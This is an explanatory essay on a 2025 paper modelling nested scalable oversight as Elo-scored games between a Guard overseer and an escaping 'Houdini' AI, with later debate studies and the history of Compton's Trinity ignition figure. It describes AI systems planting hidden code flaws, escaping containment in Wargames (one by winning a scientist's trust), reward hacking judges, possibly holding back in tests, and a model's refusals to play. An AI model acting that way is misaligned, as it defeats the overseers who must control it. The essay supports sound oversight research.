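Replacing old chips with secure ones would take years, and until then people will run powerful AI systems that nobody has proved safe. AI companies hope that weaker AI systems can help supervise stronger ones, which is called scalable oversight. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability that would help oversee more capable models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described a similar strategy, which they call bootstrapping.

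Most arguments for such plans had been qualitative. Engels and colleagues contrast this with United States safety rules, which require civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour and nuclear reactors to damage their cores less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The 2025 paper is a first attempt to calculate a failure rate for oversight.

### Scores for overseers and opponents

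Engels and colleagues model oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and Houdini, the system that is trying to get past it. Houdini is usually the more capable of the two. Each player has an Elo score for the game, and the Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ is the Guard's score and $E_H$ is Houdini's. Players with equal scores each win half their games. If Houdini leads by 400 points, the Guard wins one game in 11. The Guard would have to lead by about 1,600 points to lose no more than one game in 10,000.

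A language model has two of these task scores for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because it may be better at one role than the other. It also has a general score, which represents its overall intelligence. For the general score, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They calculated the task scores by having models play each other many times in both roles and finding the scores that best fitted the results.

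Engels and colleagues expect a model's task score to follow a three-part curve as its general score rises. The curve starts with a plateau, where models are not capable enough to play. A toddler who doesn't know the legal moves in chess will lose every game, and a slightly cleverer toddler will do no better. The curve then slopes upward, as more general ability brings more skill at the task. It ends in another plateau, where nobody can play any better. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

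If $g$ is the general score, the slope runs from $g_1$ to $g_2$, and $a$ is the height of the lower plateau, the curve is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ a + m(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ a + m(g_2 - g_1) & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $m$ is the number of task points that a model gains for each extra general point. Guards and Houdinis have separate curves. A game's results may not show all three parts of a curve, because the models tested might all be on the slope. Engels and colleagues therefore compared curves with zero, one and two plateaus, using a standard statistical measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

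### Counting to 21

They first tried the curve on a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The player who starts can always win by saying "1" and then answering each of the opponent's turns with enough numbers to make five between them, so that the opponent always continues from 1, 6, 11 or 16. Each language model had to write a short Python program that read the moves so far and chose the next one.

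The results had all three parts of the curve. The weakest models couldn't play, scores then rose with general ability, and beyond a certain point they stopped rising. The most capable models scored higher when they went first, as the mathematics predicts. The test supports the shape of the curve in a game with a short, perfect strategy, but it doesn't show where scores would level off in a harder game, or whether today's models are near that level.

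### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely, using 14 language models released by early 2025. (They left one model out of Debate and another out of Wargames.)

Mafia is a party game with five villagers, who play the Guards' role, and one secret Mafia member, who plays Houdini's. The Mafia member removes one player each night. During the day, the remaining players talk in three rounds and vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and lose once only one villager is left. Models with higher general scores did better in both roles, but performance rose faster with general score for the Guards than for Houdini.

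In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is the Guard, and both debaters count as Houdini. The 80 questions came from four existing collections, and when a question was about an article, the judge couldn't read the article. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. This may be partly because a more capable debater arguing for the wrong answer also faces a more capable one arguing for the right answer.

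In Backdoor Code, Houdini receives a correct program and has to add a hidden flaw that shows up on only one input. The Guard then examines the program five times, and its majority verdict counts. Houdini also loses if it cannot produce a working flaw in five attempts. Guards scored higher than Houdinis at every level in the test, but the Houdinis' scores rose more steeply. If both trends continue, future models will be better at adding flaws than at finding them.

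Wargames is a simulation in which a fictional company is close to building AGI. The company's AI system, Houdini, tries to escape, while a monitor, the Guard, tries to contain it. In each simulated month, both submit five actions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates, deciding what happens and, at the end, who has won. Performance in both roles rose with general ability, and it rose faster for the Guards.

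Engels and colleagues conclude from these results that people should look for oversight methods in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than Houdini does.

### A chain of overseers

A weak Guard will usually lose to a much stronger Houdini, but it might manage a slightly stronger one. In nested scalable oversight, each system that a Guard has successfully overseen becomes the next Guard and oversees a stronger system in turn. The chain fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each of the $n$ steps:

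$$p_{\text{chain}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_i - G_i)/400}}$$

$G_i$ and $H_i$ are the task scores of the Guard and the Houdini at step $i$.

The general gap, $\Delta_{\text{general}}$, is how far the final Houdini's general score exceeds the first Guard's. The task gap, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$, is the same difference in task scores. Suppose both slopes are 1, so each general point adds one task point in either role, and the steps are equally large. Then each Houdini's general score is $\Delta_{\text{general}}/n$ above its Guard's.

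Now imagine a Guard and a Houdini with the same general score. The first Guard would have to gain $\Delta_{\text{general}}$ points to match the final Houdini's general score, and with a slope of 1 it would gain as many task points. The final Houdini would then lead it by $\Delta_{\text{task}} - \Delta_{\text{general}}$, and because the lines are parallel, this is the lead at every level. At each step, Houdini also has the extra $\Delta_{\text{general}}/n$ points, which gives

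$$H_i - G_i = \Delta_{\text{task}} - \Delta_{\text{general}} + \frac{\Delta_{\text{general}}}{n}.$$

With a general gap of 500 and a task gap of 300, Houdini's lead at equal ability is $300 - 500 = -200$, meaning the Guard leads by 200. A single step has to cover the full general gap of 500, so Houdini's lead becomes $-200 + 500 = 300$. With two steps of 250, Houdini's lead at each step is $-200 + 250 = 50$.

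| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Oversight is most likely to succeed with two steps. A third step makes each contest easier for the Guard, but it also adds another contest the Guard must win, which lowers the overall chance of success. Even with very small steps, the Guard's lead never exceeds 200 points and its chance of winning each contest never exceeds 76 per cent, so a very long chain will almost certainly fail somewhere.

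Extra steps can help only if the Guard has the advantage at equal ability, which here means that the general gap is larger than the task gap. If we swap the numbers, with a general gap of 300 and a task gap of 500, one step succeeds 5.3 per cent of the time and two steps only 1.4 per cent. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches

$$n^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{general}} \ln 10}{400},$$

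or about one step for every 174 general points. A general gap of 1,500 would call for eight or nine steps.

If the task gap stays at 300 and the general gap grows from 500 to 1,000, oversight becomes much easier, and a chain of six steps succeeds about 76 per cent of the time. Houdini now needs 1,000 extra general points to gain its 300-point lead, so at equal ability the Guard leads by 700. With nesting, each Guard faces an opponent only slightly more intelligent than itself, so it keeps most of that lead. In the real games, the two gaps usually grow together, and a stronger Houdini is harder to oversee.

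If the Guards' slope is steeper, their advantage grows further up the chain, so longer chains become worthwhile. If the Houdinis' slope is steeper, as in Backdoor Code, the Guards start with an advantage and eventually lose it. In that game, two steps are best over a middle range, and one step is best beyond it.

### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the lines they had fitted for the four games. They calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed against a final Houdini 400 general points above the first Guard. With that gap, people comparing the two systems' answers on Chatbot Arena would prefer Houdini's about 91 per cent of the time.

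| Game | Role with the steeper slope | Chance that the best chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is by far the highest, but a judge who guessed every answer would score 50 per cent, and one who knew only 3.4 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 51.7 per cent. As the gap grows, Debate's success rate falls towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Engels and colleagues report that the success rate in their games soon approaches zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though guessing prevents this in Debate.

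The first version of the paper mentioned only a success rate "below 52%" at a gap of 400 points. Clark (2025) quoted that figure in issue 411 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, and called the results "slightly reassuring". The October 2025 version, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the four rates separately in its abstract. They are less reassuring, because the 52% came from the one game where guessing works well, and oversight fails about nine times in ten in the other three.

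Clark took away the lesson that even a "dumb" guard could supervise a genius if it could take 100 actions for each one the genius took. That seems reasonable, but Engels and colleagues did not test it. Their model has no variable for speed, and in Wargames both sides take five actions a month. A simple test would be to give the monitor more actions a month than the AI system.

The calculation covers a single chain, and developers might have to build a new one for every generation of AI. If each chain fails with probability $q$ (for superintelligence, the Compton constant), a new one begins after every interval $\tau$, and any failure is permanent, the probability that people are still in control after time $t$ is

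$$P(t) = (1 - q)^{t/\tau}.$$

If one chain starts each year and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the probability that none has failed drops to a half in about six and a half years. Reducing the failure rate to 1 per cent extends this to 69 years. Starting new chains less often would also lengthen this period, so Engels and colleagues want policymakers to consider how often the risk arises as well as how large it is.

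### What the games measure

Engels and colleagues told each model in these games to act as Guard or Houdini, but none of the models had learned through training to work against an overseer. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest training models to behave adversarially, which they could not do because companies control many of the models. Such training might make Houdinis much harder to oversee, but it might also produce better Guards, so the estimated chance of successful oversight could be too high or too low.

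A model's willingness to play affects its score too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. Other models may have agreed to play but held back, in which case their scores as Houdini would understate their ability.

In Backdoor Code, a high score as Houdini mostly reflects programming ability. More capable models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past a Guard than those of weaker models. Once models produce a working flaw every time, they can't improve their scores further in this way, so the steep slope in that game may be a poor predictor of how future models will score.

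Wargames depends on the judgement of its narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides which plans succeed. It can judge only whether a plan sounds plausible in a story, because the plans are never tested on a real computer or company. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the contestants, so it judged some games in which another copy of it was playing. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that planning or containing a breakout in a simulation is very different from doing so in reality.

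The general scores also have problems, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like and companies have an incentive to raise their ratings. Clark described *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an investigation of the site by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in a month before launching Llama 4. The site let favoured companies do this and publish only the best result. Engels and colleagues cite the investigation but still consider the ratings a reasonably reliable measure.

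That may be true of the models tested in the paper, but people may not be able to tell which of two superintelligent systems gave the better answer if both answers are far beyond their understanding. Votes would then split evenly, and a vastly more intelligent system might be rated only slightly above its predecessor. Nobody knows how many Chatbot Arena points separate people from superintelligence, or whether the scale extends that far.

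Even the success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated, because no two models in the experiments were that far apart. The weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a rating of 1103, and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o, had 1377, a difference of 274 points. The rates come from extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither role reaches a plateau.

Mafia shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the villagers ignore the discussion and draw lots each day, and all vote for whoever is chosen. If the game starts with a day, they have a one in six chance of removing the Mafia member at once. If they fail, they lose another villager that night and have a one in four chance the next day. If they fail again, the Mafia member wins. Their total chance is

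$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{4} = 37.5\%.$$

If the game starts with a night, villagers who vote by drawing lots have about a 47 per cent chance of winning. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the games other than Debate, but that doesn't seem true of Mafia under the rules they describe. A persuasive opponent could lead villagers to vote worse than chance, but they could always go back to drawing lots. So a Guard that is losing badly can do much better than the fitted line predicts, and 13.5 per cent is probably too low an estimate of the best overseers can do in this game.

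The method is therefore the most useful part of the study. A developer could replace Mafia with a more realistic contest, measure the two slopes, and calculate how many steps of oversight to use. Engels and colleagues call their games relatively simple and consider more realistic tests the most important next step. One setting they suggest is AI control, in which developers assume a model may be working against them and try to prevent it from doing harm.

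### Whether each step is independent

Multiplying the success rates assumes that what happens at one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

If the steps depend on each other, the chain could be more or less reliable than the product of their success rates. In the worked example, two independent steps that each succeed 42.9 per cent of the time give the chain an 18.4 per cent chance of success. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they relied on the same technique, the chain would succeed 42.9 per cent of the time. But if the first Guard approves a system with a fault that it couldn't detect, that system becomes the second Guard, and it may do worse in the role than the models that Engels and colleagues tested.

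Treating a won game as a successful step also assumes that detecting a problem leads to a trustworthy model. Identifying the Mafia member doesn't turn it into a villager, and finding a flaw in a program doesn't make the model that wrote it trustworthy. A real developer would have to retrain the model or choose another, then decide whether to trust the result as the next Guard. The games don't measure how often that would work.

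In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a similar chain, in which AI agents help people assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. If the assessment is favourable, the new agents help assess the generation after that. They argue that the chain can fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Much of the work involves judgements that people tend to get systematically wrong, such as what a laboratory test implies about behaviour in the real world. Agents that learn from human approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

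It is hard to put realistic numbers into the 2025 model when nobody can tell whether an assessment was correct. In the game Mafia, the researchers know who the Mafia member is, so they can count how often the villagers are right. Without a known answer, they can't count the failures, and the estimated success rate at each step could be much too high.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating several pieces of evidence as independent when the agents that produced them share weights and training data. For example, if the five verdicts in Backdoor Code were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right 68 per cent of the time. If copies of the same model always made the same mistakes, five verdicts would be no better than one. Engels and colleagues measured the majority's success directly, so their figures account for any shared mistakes. A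 developer who calculated the benefit of extra judges from one judge's record could easily overestimate it.

### Later experiments with debate

The paper drew little discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a page on scalable oversight lists the 30 April 2025 post about it with 39 points and one comment. The comment asked whether debate was limited by how well a model could resist deception. This appears to be true for the judge in the paper's results, because only the judges' scores rose with general ability.

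Researchers have since studied debate in more detail than the other three games. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cite the 2025 paper as finding that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but they don't mention the effect of guessing. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

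The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Unlike the other two, the successful pairs had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's overall ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. If this holds more widely, developers can't tell from a general score alone whether oversight will work, and would have to test the particular models. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a law.

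In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, the same researchers said that debate helped when the judge's capability was above a certain threshold. This resembles the lower plateau in the 2025 model, where a player is too weak to benefit from extra ability. The result does not fit perfectly with their earlier finding about overall ability, which may mean that ability matters up to the threshold and other things matter beyond it.

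The choice of oversight game can change the slope. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, the collaborative method beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points. With two stronger judges, it did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points. In the 2025 model's terms, collaboration gives the Guard a higher starting point but a flatter slope. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, but it suggests that a chain might use collaboration at the bottom and debate further up, whereas Engels and colleagues used a single game throughout each chain they calculated.

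None of the 2025 paper's four games had human players, although people would presumably have to oversee the first system in a real chain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. They judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the risks of "mirror life", before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The proportion of correct judgements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, but didn't rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

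AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall may have been due to chance. Voting or deliberating did not significantly improve the accuracy of groups of up to seven AI judges, while a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These results are encouraging for a first step with human judges, but less so for later steps, where AI systems would do the judging. Even people were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time after reading a debate on their own.

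All of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Engels and colleagues based their version on work by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who pointed out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that they had no direct evidence about debate as a way of training models. This matters because developers want to use debate to decide which answers to reward, and a model rewarded for persuading a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

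*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which stronger models learned from a weaker AI judge's decisions. Models trained with debate did less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained with an AI judge that scored answers without a debate. But the researchers think that with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also found it harder to teach a debater to persuade the judge of the right answer than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

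This casts doubt on the 2025 paper's most hopeful finding, that more capable debaters are no harder to judge. The debaters in that study knew how to argue but had not practised against the judge. If training makes Houdini's line slope upward, a developer who relied on the old, flat line would overestimate the judge's chances at every step, and the error would grow with the strength of the system being overseen.

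## Where the 90 per cent figure comes from and how it compares with Trinity

Engels and colleagues used the term "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. They left calculating it to future work with more realistic contests. But in May 2025, soon after their paper came out, The Guardian reported that Tegmark had made calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

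Engels and colleagues wanted an estimate because experts disagree widely about the risk. By their account, Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considered loss of control the default outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the probability at 10 to 20 per cent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought it negligible.

### What the 90 per cent might refer to

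The Guardian gives the figure in its reporter's words, not in a quotation from Tegmark, and doesn't explain how he reached it or what he assumed. In the direct quotations, he says companies "have to calculate the percentage" but doesn't give one himself.

The number resembles some of the paper's results. The model gives the probability that the overseers win, so the probability of escape is one minus that. Engels and colleagues wrote that the win probability was itself the estimate of the escape risk, which must be a slip, since better oversight would then mean a higher risk. At a gap of 400 points, the overseers fail about nine times in ten in three of the four games. Tegmark may have had those results in mind, but this is only inferred from the similar numbers.

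Deriving 90 per cent from these games requires assuming that superintelligence will be about 400 points ahead of the best trusted overseer, that the games are about as hard as the real task, and that developers have no other protection. With a gap of 1,000 points, the same method gives a probability of escape close to 100 per cent in every game except Debate. The 90 per cent therefore seems more likely to be Tegmark's own judgement, perhaps informed by the games, than a result of the model.

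The Guardian's wording also describes a different event from the one in the paper. If we leave aside catastrophes that a system causes while still under human control, the probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence is

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{escape}).$$

The Compton constant is the middle of three factors. If people have a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence, the Compton constant is 90 per cent, and an escaped system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 27 per cent. People in the AI industry often state an overall figure of this kind as their "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess. By doom, some mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. "Pose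 an existential threat" is even vaguer, because a system can pose a threat that it never carries out. Two people who give figures of 90 and 20 per cent may therefore disagree less than it seems.

### The control half-life

Engels and colleagues also define a control half-life, the time after which people have a one in two chance of still being in control. It follows from their formula for repeated chains of oversight, with the Compton constant as $p$ and one independent attempt after every interval $\tau$:

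$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

(An early version of their paper omits the logarithm in the denominator, which would make the half-life negative.)

| Chance of failure per attempt | Half-life | Chance of still being in control after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 intervals | 90% |
| 10% | 6.6 intervals | 35% |
| 90% | 0.3 intervals | 1 in 10 billion |

People can lose control only when developers make an attempt, so a half-life of 0.3 intervals means that people will probably lose control at the first attempt, not that they will lose it partway through an interval.

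When $p$ is small, the half-life is about $0.69\,\tau/p$, so halving the risk of each attempt helps as much as waiting twice as long between attempts. But if $p$ is 90 per cent, longer intervals would achieve little, because people would still have only a one in ten chance of getting through the first attempt. To lower that risk, they would have to reduce $p$ or not make the attempt.

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same. If it started at 10 per cent and developers learned enough to halve it each time, people would have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping control forever. If it started at 1 per cent but doubled each time because the systems became harder to oversee, the chance of still being in control would fall below one half at the sixth attempt. In the games, success rates fall as the gap between overseer and system grows, which suggests that the second pattern is a serious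 possibility.

### Three versions of Compton's figure

The fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere arose in 1942, when a small group of physicists met in Berkeley. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the meeting in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller pointed out that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, took this "terrible possibility" to his superior, Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified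 assumptions in Teller's calculation.

The number comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Yiu quotes the passage in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (2020). Compton told Buck that he would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown that the chance of vaporising the earth was more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figures were "slightly less".

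Later writers changed the number.

| Account | Chance of catastrophe | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's article, as quoted by Yiu | Slightly less than 3 in 1 million | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Engels and colleagues | Less than 3 in 100,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The Guardian and Horgan | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Buck's figure is the right one to use for what Compton reportedly said. Engels and colleagues' figure is ten times too high, and The Guardian's is about nine times too low. The Guardian's sentence closely resembles one in a note that Horgan added to his interview, so the newspaper may have repeated his mistake. Three in a million was the limit above which Compton said he would stop, which all three accounts make easy to overlook. Buck reported that the calculated risk was lower but did not give the number.

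Compton may not have said this. In the 1970s, after a professor of radiation physics revived the scare by citing Buck's article, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that she probably reported him correctly, because as far as Kent knows Compton never tried to correct her. When Kent put the question to Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought the figure was "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

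Bethe's two explanations of the figure differ, but neither attributes it to the physicists' work. In 1991, he added that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor the much better ones by Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. If that is right, the number that Tegmark's constant is in effect named after did not come from a calculation.

### What the physicists calculated

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out their argument in a 1946 report, a year after the Trinity test, although Bethe said the question was settled before the test. They asked whether burning air could produce energy faster than it lost it, not how likely the air was to ignite.

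Hot air would gain energy when nitrogen nuclei fused. It would lose energy mainly because fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which passes straight out through the transparent air. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region would have to gain energy at least as fast as it lost it. The physicists therefore calculated a "safety factor" at each temperature $T$:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}}.$$

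The reaction could spread only if $S$ fell to 1 or below.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, even at low speeds at which their electric charges would normally keep them apart. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts. If the air could not burn under these assumptions, it could not burn in reality, whatever the true reaction rate was.

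Yiu writes that at 11 billion degrees the air would gain only a thousandth of the energy it lost, so $S$ would be about 1,000. The bombs reach tens of millions of degrees. $S$ falls quickly as the temperature rises, but it never reaches 1. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's statement that it drops to "only about 1.6", which the physicists found disquieting. That happens at a little over 100 billion degrees.

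A bomb would also have to heat enough air. In a small volume, the particles released by fusion would fly out before they could heat the nitrogen around them. The physicists considered a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres, which contains about $4 \times 10^{31}$ nuclei. By a rough calculation, heating those nuclei to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, even if all the energy went into them. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a volume that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy. The physicists concluded that this effect, called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton, would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

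They did, however, mention a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way than they had considered, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through its shock and radioactive contamination. Kent nevertheless considers the refutation fairly definitive. He finds nothing in the report resembling a risk estimate, and no results from which to derive one.

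Bethe's public statements became firmer over time. After the war, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In the 1970s, he wrote that it "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When the government asked for a reassessment, Roger Batzel, the director of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, reported that neither the air nor the sea could sustain the reaction, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield.

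The physicists thus calculated a margin of safety rather than a probability of ignition. A margin of 1.6 means that the losses would exceed the gains by 60 per cent in the worst case considered. To turn this into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the argument was to be wrong, which the physicists did not do.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tegmark's analogy is fair in one respect. The physicists took an alarming possibility seriously before the test, stated their assumptions and had colleagues check the work. Tegmark wants AI companies to be at least as careful. He told The Guardian that if several of them agreed on a Compton constant, their agreement would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

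The Trinity physicists agreed because they could all apply the same well-tested equations to a narrow question. They knew what air is made of, how electrons radiate and how much energy a bomb releases. Where they didn't know a value, they could assume one that was certain to overstate the danger. By contrast, nobody has an accepted theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, or equations for calculating what it could do. The 2025 paper has only lines fitted to game scores, which may not hold at higher levels of ability.

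Exaggerating the danger doesn't help with AI in the same way either. The physicists could assume that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction and still find a margin of 1.6. The corresponding assumption about superintelligence is that it defeats any overseer, which makes the Compton constant 100 per cent by assumption, so the calculation adds no information. A less extreme assumption would require a limit on what the system can do, and people don't know that limit.

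The physicists could also compare their conclusions with nature. In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions would be less frequent there. Later physicists used natural evidence to limit the estimated risk that a particle collider would create a form of matter that consumed the earth. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, one group calculated that ten years of experiments carried a risk of at most one in 100,000 on its most cautious assumptions, and much less on others. Kent stresses that such a figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and that it depends on assumptions about the particles. No superintelligent system has existed, so nobody can derive a limit of this kind for AI.

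Nuclear tests could not have replaced the physics calculations. Governments have set off roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. If each had carried Compton's three in a million risk of igniting it, the chance of a catastrophe from all of them would still have been only about 0.15 per cent. The fact that the atmosphere never ignited is therefore very weak evidence against his figure. Similarly, a few successful attempts to oversee powerful AI would not show that the risk was as low as one in a million, although they would be strong evidence against a 90 per cent risk per attempt.

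Axios states that no scientific way exists to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. That is true of the whole question, but parts of it can be narrowed enough for the kind of reasoning used in 1945. Suppose an AI system's weights fill one terabyte, the system cannot compress them, and secure hardware limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second. However intelligent the system is, it needs at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to send a full copy of itself over that connection. Like the nitrogen calculation, this gives a physical limit instead of a probability and requires no theory of intelligence. It is closer to the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 than to the oversight games of 2025.

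But the limit covers only that connection, and an AI system may have other ways to escape. In one of Engels and colleagues' Wargames, the system won the trust of a fictional scientist, who carried it out of the building on a hard drive.

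## Whether such probabilities can guide decisions

In demanding that AI companies calculate the risk of losing control, Tegmark assumes that someone could use the answer. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor will fail, compare that rate with a limit, and decide whether to run the reactor. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the risk from superintelligence well enough to make such a comparison, and about who should act on the estimate.

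### Safety targets for aircraft and reactors

Engels and colleagues give limits for aircraft and reactors as examples and call them requirements, but judging by their references, these limits seem to be something weaker. The aircraft figure, one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, comes from a Federal Aviation Administration report on progress towards an agency goal. The reactor figure comes from a staff paper proposing changes to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy statement. US guidance for airliner designers is much stricter than the aircraft figure. Designers have to show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

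Such targets are useful because engineers have long records of how often parts such as pumps and valves break, and can combine them to estimate how often everything needed to cool a core would fail at once. At the reactor limit of one in 10,000 per year, a country with 100 reactors would expect core damage about once a century. It might accept that, since a damaged core may release little radiation and the other 99 reactors would keep running. Losing control of superintelligence could be permanent, so the limit for that risk would have to be much lower.

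In December 2025, Stuart Russell suggested that AI companies should prove they could keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a limit he compared with the standards for nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admitted the risk might be as high as one in three and could not justify their numbers. His limit is 10,000 times stricter than the one for reactor core damage, which is reasonable if losing control would be that much worse.

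The right limit also depends on who bears the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would decline. But the passenger can decline only because the driver asks first, and can judge the offer only by knowing roughly how likely a crash is. If the driver had just called the risk "low", the passenger might have accepted.

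### What AI companies publish

AI companies mostly describe the risk in words. Anthropic's system card of September 2026, for example, rates the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) as "low". Such a rating may rest on a lot of careful testing, but one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, without either noticing that they disagree by a factor of 10,000.

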